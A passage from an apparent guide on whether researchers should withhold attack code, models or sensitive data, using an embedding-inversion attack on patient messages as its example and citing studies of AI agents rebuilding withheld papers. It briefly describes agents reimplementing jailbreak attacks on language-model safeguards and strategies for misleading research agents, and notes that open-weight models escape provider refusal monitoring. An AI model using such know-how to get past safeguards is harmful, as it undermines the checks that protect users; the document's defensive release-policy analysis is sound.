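> We withhold the embeddings of 12,400 patient messages because our attack recovered a diagnosis from 31% of them, and patients cannot undo the exposure. Noise strong enough to cut this rate below 2% made the embeddings useless for search. The hospital's data agreement also forbids us to share embeddings, even with reviewers. We provide our code and the embeddings of 2,000 invented messages, on which the attack recovers 29% of diagnoses, and will publish both on acceptance. Researchers whom the hospital approves can rerun the full test on its servers. We notified the hospital and the embedding provider in March 2026, and the hospital has since restricted access to its database. We will reconsider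 this decision in January 2028.

Each sentence answers a question that a reviewer is likely to ask:

| Sentence about | What it does |
|---|---|
| The 12,400 embeddings | Identifies exactly what is missing, so that the team cannot use one sensitive file as an excuse to withhold others |
| The 31% recovery rate | Replaces a general claim of danger with a measurement, and counts diagnoses because they can hurt patients even when the wording is wrong |
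| Noise | Shows that the team tried a less restrictive form of release and why it failed |
| The data agreement | Explains why the team cannot submit the embeddings confidentially, as USENIX would otherwise expect for 2027 |
| The code and invented messages | Gives reviewers something to run, with a result close enough to 31% to make that figure plausible |
| The hospital's servers | Offers a way to check the 31% itself, which the invented messages cannot confirm |
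| Notification | States who received the warning, when, and what they did about it |
| January 2028 | Sets a date for reviewing the decision, so that it does not become permanent through neglect |

This version omits the hospital's name because reviewers must not be able to identify the authors. The team can add the name to the published paper if the hospital agrees. NeurIPS asks for only one or two sentences per answer, so the team could answer "no" to question 5, give the main reason and refer reviewers to the full statement in an appendix.

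The 31% is a fair measure of the risk that releasing these embeddings would add, because attackers cannot invert embeddings they don't have. A team withholding attack code would instead report how much its attack improves on the best public one.

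## Whether withholding holds after publication

Withholding an artefact protects people only while attackers have no other way to get it. Someone may rebuild it from the paper, as students did with GPT-2, or an approved user may leak a copy. How long the protection lasts depends mainly on the kind of artefact.

A reader who understands a method can recreate its code and prompts, and one who can pay for the training can replace a model trained on public text. Nobody can rebuild private records, or embeddings of them, from a description. Withheld names of targets usually stay secret too, except in a study of public posts, where a reader can find them by repeating the attack, as later teams did with Anthropic's interviews.

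### Rebuilding code from a paper

Researchers could often reproduce machine learning papers without the authors' code before they had AI agents to help. One effort, reported in 2019, reproduced 162 of 255 papers this way. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, cite that figure and measure how well agents do now. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, decided how close an agent had to come to it, and allowed up to 96 hours on an H100, a fast data-centre chip. Four agents tried each paper once.

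| What the agents could use besides the paper | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Public data only | 33 | 15% |

Across all three groups, the average run cost $12.21, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66 on average, including the cost of failed runs. If runs without code also averaged $12.21, their 13 successes in 132 attempts cost about $124 each.

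An attacker would probably do better than 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time on average, and the agents' most common mistake was to write a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A competent person supervising the agent would catch that. An attacker also doesn't need to match the published figure. If a rebuilt inversion attack recovered 35% of health questions instead of Elaasar and Lopes's 47.4%, the benchmark would probably count it as a failure, but the attacker could still read 3,500 of 10,000 private messages.

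The missing code may not explain the whole gap between 41% and 15%, because the groups contain different papers. Authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully. Having the code doesn't guarantee a match either. *ReproBridge* (2026) used the official code for 36 ICML 2026 papers, and 70.3% of 1,463 results agreed with the published numbers. Of the rest, some disagreed, and others would not run or needed too much computing.

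Other tests from 2026 give mixed evidence. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) tested agents on four papers and barred them from using the papers' original code. All 12 runs, three on each paper, matched every target, 158 in total. This is weaker evidence than the match rate suggests, because the agents chose the targets and the rules for accepting a match. The papers also describe well-known methods, so the models had probably seen public code for them.

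AI agents seem to replicate research better when they are familiar with it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to recreate each of 310 figures from well-known papers. Every agent scored lower on more recent papers, perhaps because models have read less about them. Success with well-known papers is therefore a poor guide to whether agents can replicate a new attack paper. But Falck and colleagues also trained a small model to direct a coding agent. On papers from fields outside its training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, which suggests that better supervision alone can raise success rates.

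Missing code seems to make results harder for AI agents to reproduce in social science too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two leading coding agents the original data and code for results already known to reproduce, and concluded that such agents were becoming reliable at reproducing them. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to write the code themselves, and all of them had trouble getting more than individual numbers right.

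More people can also now try to recreate what a paper withholds. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. An interesting attack paper could attract a similar crowd, though the event did not test whether people could reproduce papers without released code.

Security researchers already use agents to rebuild code from papers. *LockForge* (2025) produces running code from papers on logic locking, a way to protect chip designs from copying, because authors in that field rarely release their own. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five attacks on language models' safeguards, chosen partly because rebuilt versions had beaten the originals. Average success was 66.5% for versions that agents rebuilt from the paper alone, 86.3%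 for versions rebuilt with the authors' code, and 77.0% in the original papers.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an older RAND study in which developing a working exploit for a software flaw took a median of 22 days. AI models are quickly getting better at offensive security. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

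### What a team gains by keeping its code

A team that publishes its full method but withholds the code probably delays attackers for some time, though the delay gets shorter each year. If nobody will use that time to protect people, withholding the code mostly makes work for those who want to check the result, since they also have to rebuild the code.

The argument that secrecy stops unskilled people is also getting weaker. Lermen and colleagues withheld their deanonymisation code mainly to avoid making the attack trivial, and an agent that can write the code removes much of the remaining difficulty. A commercial provider might detect and refuse such a request, but three of the four models in *RECLAIM*, including the strongest overall, have weights that anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

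Pan and colleagues described their strategies for misleading research agents but withheld the scripts that automate them. Their paper includes templates, which a coding agent can routinely turn into a script. Withholding the scripts therefore seems likely to lose its protective value sooner than withholding the tested collections of misleading documents, which took optimisation as well as programming to produce.

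Recreating a withheld model also means paying for computing. Elaasar and Lopes's inversion models for the OpenAI embeddings took about 62 hours to train on five graphics cards, or 310 card-hours. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for an H100, this comes to $620. Since the training code is public, an attacker could replace the withheld models for roughly that amount, plus the labour of assembling the data and getting everything to run.

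Before deciding whether to withhold its code, a team can give several agents the paper without the code, on computers it controls, and count how many produce a working attack. Suppose it makes 20 attempts at $12 each. If three work, a working copy costs about $80. If none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and a working copy could cost as little as $86. Even 20 failures are therefore weak evidence that the code is hard to rebuild. The team should also let a person help the agent in some attempts, because a real attacker could.

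### Whether public exploit code leads to more attacks

Software security has much better records of attacks than machine learning does, but they only partly show whether withholding holds after publication. Mosk notes that the supply of public exploit code is only loosely linked to its use in attacks. Attackers never use many of the published exploits, and many of their attacks rely on unpublished code.

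Few flaws get public exploit code, but when it does appear, it often appears quickly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Householder and colleagues that found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued flaws, about 4%. The median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits appeared much later. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploits on GitHub for 2.5% of flaws, and the delay has shrunk each year. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* reports a median delay of 12 days for serious flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have a public exploit. The samples differ too much for the delays to show a trend between studies.

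In a study that *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises, Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that attackers read disclosures, but it doesn't show what exploit code adds, because the increase followed disclosure of the flaw, with or without code.

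Exploit code also often comes too late to cause the first attack. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers. In 97 of them (70%), attacks began before the flaw was public or fixed. Withholding a later demonstration could not have prevented those attacks, although it might have limited how many others joined in.

A simple comparison of how often attackers use flaws with and without public exploit code would be misleading, because researchers and attackers both prefer popular software. Suppose that 100 flaws affect popular programs and 900 affect obscure ones, and that half of the popular group and 5% of the obscure group have public exploit code. Attackers use 20% of the popular group and 1% of the obscure group, whether or not the code is public. They would use 11% of the flaws with public code and only 2% of those without it, even though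 the code had no effect.

Timing can also mislead, because researchers sometimes publish an exploit in response to attacks that have already begun. Public code also helps security companies write rules that detect attacks, so more attacks are recorded. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* adds that the date of the first attack is rarely public. A convincing study would compare similar flaws disclosed at the same time and count attacks in the days before and after the code appeared.

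The earlier finding that full disclosure makes attacks happen sooner without increasing their total is still the most useful for a release decision, although it too concerns disclosure in general. It suggests that a team should worry about exploit code mainly when defenders need weeks to respond. Even this is uncertain for machine learning attacks, because nobody keeps a record of people who inverted stolen embeddings or unmasked a former partner. A team that releases its code and hears of no misuse has therefore learned very little about whether any occurred.

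### Copies that survive a withdrawal

Some teams plan to take down a released artefact if it causes trouble, but this rarely works because they cannot delete the copies other people have already made. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) collected 1,388 code releases from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The GitHub repositories averaged 19 forks, which are copies under other people's accounts, and the Zenodo records averaged 1,283 downloads, though some of those came from evaluation committees.

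The best-documented cases are face datasets. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied withdrawn image collections, including DukeMTMC, taken from cameras on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, face photographs that Microsoft had gathered from the web. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) recounts that published papers had used the withdrawn collections hundreds of times within months, and that researchers were still using them in peer-reviewed work.

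*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found MS-Celeb-1M still available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, after its creators had taken it down. New datasets that other researchers had made from it also stayed online. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), datasets made from others often lose the original warnings, so a later user may not know that the source has been withdrawn.

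Use of a withdrawn dataset seems to decline eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, but found only four in December 2022. The two counts may have used different search methods, and neither covers private copies.

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. The nonprofit LAION took it offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. New users can now avoid the harmful links, but older copies of the list and the models trained on them remain.

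*Multimodal datasets* argues against withdrawal as a general answer, because withdrawing a dataset makes it harder for outsiders to examine and doesn't solve the problems that led to the withdrawal. This objection is fair for a large dataset that companies will keep using privately, but less persuasive for a small set of patient messages. Taking the messages down at least protects the patients from casual readers, and the hospital can let approved researchers examine its own copy.

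Restricted access can fail if someone leaks the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. The real rate is unknown. A team can reduce the number of copies by keeping an artefact on its own server and letting people run it there.

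### Released code that is itself insecure

Code can also harm the people who download it. Artefact evaluation doesn't check whether the code is safe to run. Rani ran automated scanners on the 1,388 releases and got 132,431 distinct warnings about possible security problems. Scanners raise many false alarms, so Rani examined 250 of the warnings in context, five for each of the 50 most widespread types.

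Of these, 138 were false alarms and 102 called only for preventive improvements. In the other 10, an outsider could plausibly exploit the code if somebody reused it. One program saved its work in a file and later loaded that file before checking that it was genuine. Researchers in that field share such files, so somebody could distribute a doctored one to run their own code on a colleague's computer.

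The sample was not representative of all warnings, and the results don't show what share of releases are dangerous. But even a few unsafe programs matter in this field because of where people run them. A hospital that wants to know whether its embeddings leak would run the attack code on systems that hold its patient records, and a flaw in the code could expose those records.

This is a reason to repair code before releasing it, not to withhold it. A team can run the same scanners, remove passwords and access keys, and say in the instructions which inputs the program trusts. An AI agent can help sort the scanners' warnings. The best version of Rani's tool, using Claude Sonnet 5, separated real concerns from false alarms with 94.4% accuracy on the 250 examples. Until the team fixes the remaining problems, it can advise users to run the code on an isolated computer.

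### A routine for reviewing the decision

The protection from withholding changes over time, so when a team publishes its paper, it should set a date to reconsider what it withheld. Six months is reasonable for attack code and prompts, because the coding agents that might rebuild them are improving quickly. Private records need less frequent reviews, because better coding agents don't make them safe to release. The team should review sooner if a vendor announces a fix, a similar tool appears or a copy leaks.

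A plan to withhold an artefact should name who decides whether to release it later. The authors know the artefact best, but they may want to keep a useful tool from competitors, or may have moved on to other work. One author and one outsider, such as a research data officer, could decide together. The *State of AI Ethics Report* discusses giving datasets to an independent steward for their whole life, but doubts that anyone will fund this. Naming two people and setting a review date costs much less, though those people will need successors.

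The team should also **record requests**, with the date, the purpose, the answer and the reason for any refusal. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* recommends judging requests for sensitive data case by case, and a record helps the team do so consistently. The record is also evidence for the review. If a dozen hospitals have asked for an inversion model to test their own systems, the team probably underestimated the model's value to defenders. The access programme may be too hard to find if nobody has asked in two years.

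| Artefact | What to check at the review | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | Whether a fix is in use, and whether agents can rebuild the code | Users have the fix, or a public tool works about as well |
| Trained attack model | The current price of training another | Retraining has become cheap and easy, or an equivalent model is public |
| Prompts | Whether they still work on current models | They have stopped working, or similar ones are public |
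| Private records and their embeddings | Whether anyone still needs them, and whether a copy has leaked | Only if the people concerned and the data provider agree |

To judge whether a public tool is equivalent to the withheld attack, the team runs it on the same test data. If the withheld attack recovers 47% of texts, the public one recovers 45%, and the withheld one isn't much easier to use, there is little reason for secrecy under the marginal-harm formula. The team can then release the code after the security check.

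A leak affects the decision differently for code and records. Once attack code is circulating widely, withholding the official copy mainly disadvantages defenders. Leaked medical records still deserve protection, because every further copy can reach someone who knows the patient. The team should warn the data provider and the people affected, and should not treat the leak as permission to publish.

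For records, the review may end in deletion instead of release. When the study no longer needs checking and the data agreement allows it, destroying the team's copy removes one source of future leaks. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises researchers to anticipate that a dataset may later be withdrawn, and a team that releases data should plan for this. It can number each version and ask users to register for notices, so that it can at least tell them to stop using copies it cannot recall.
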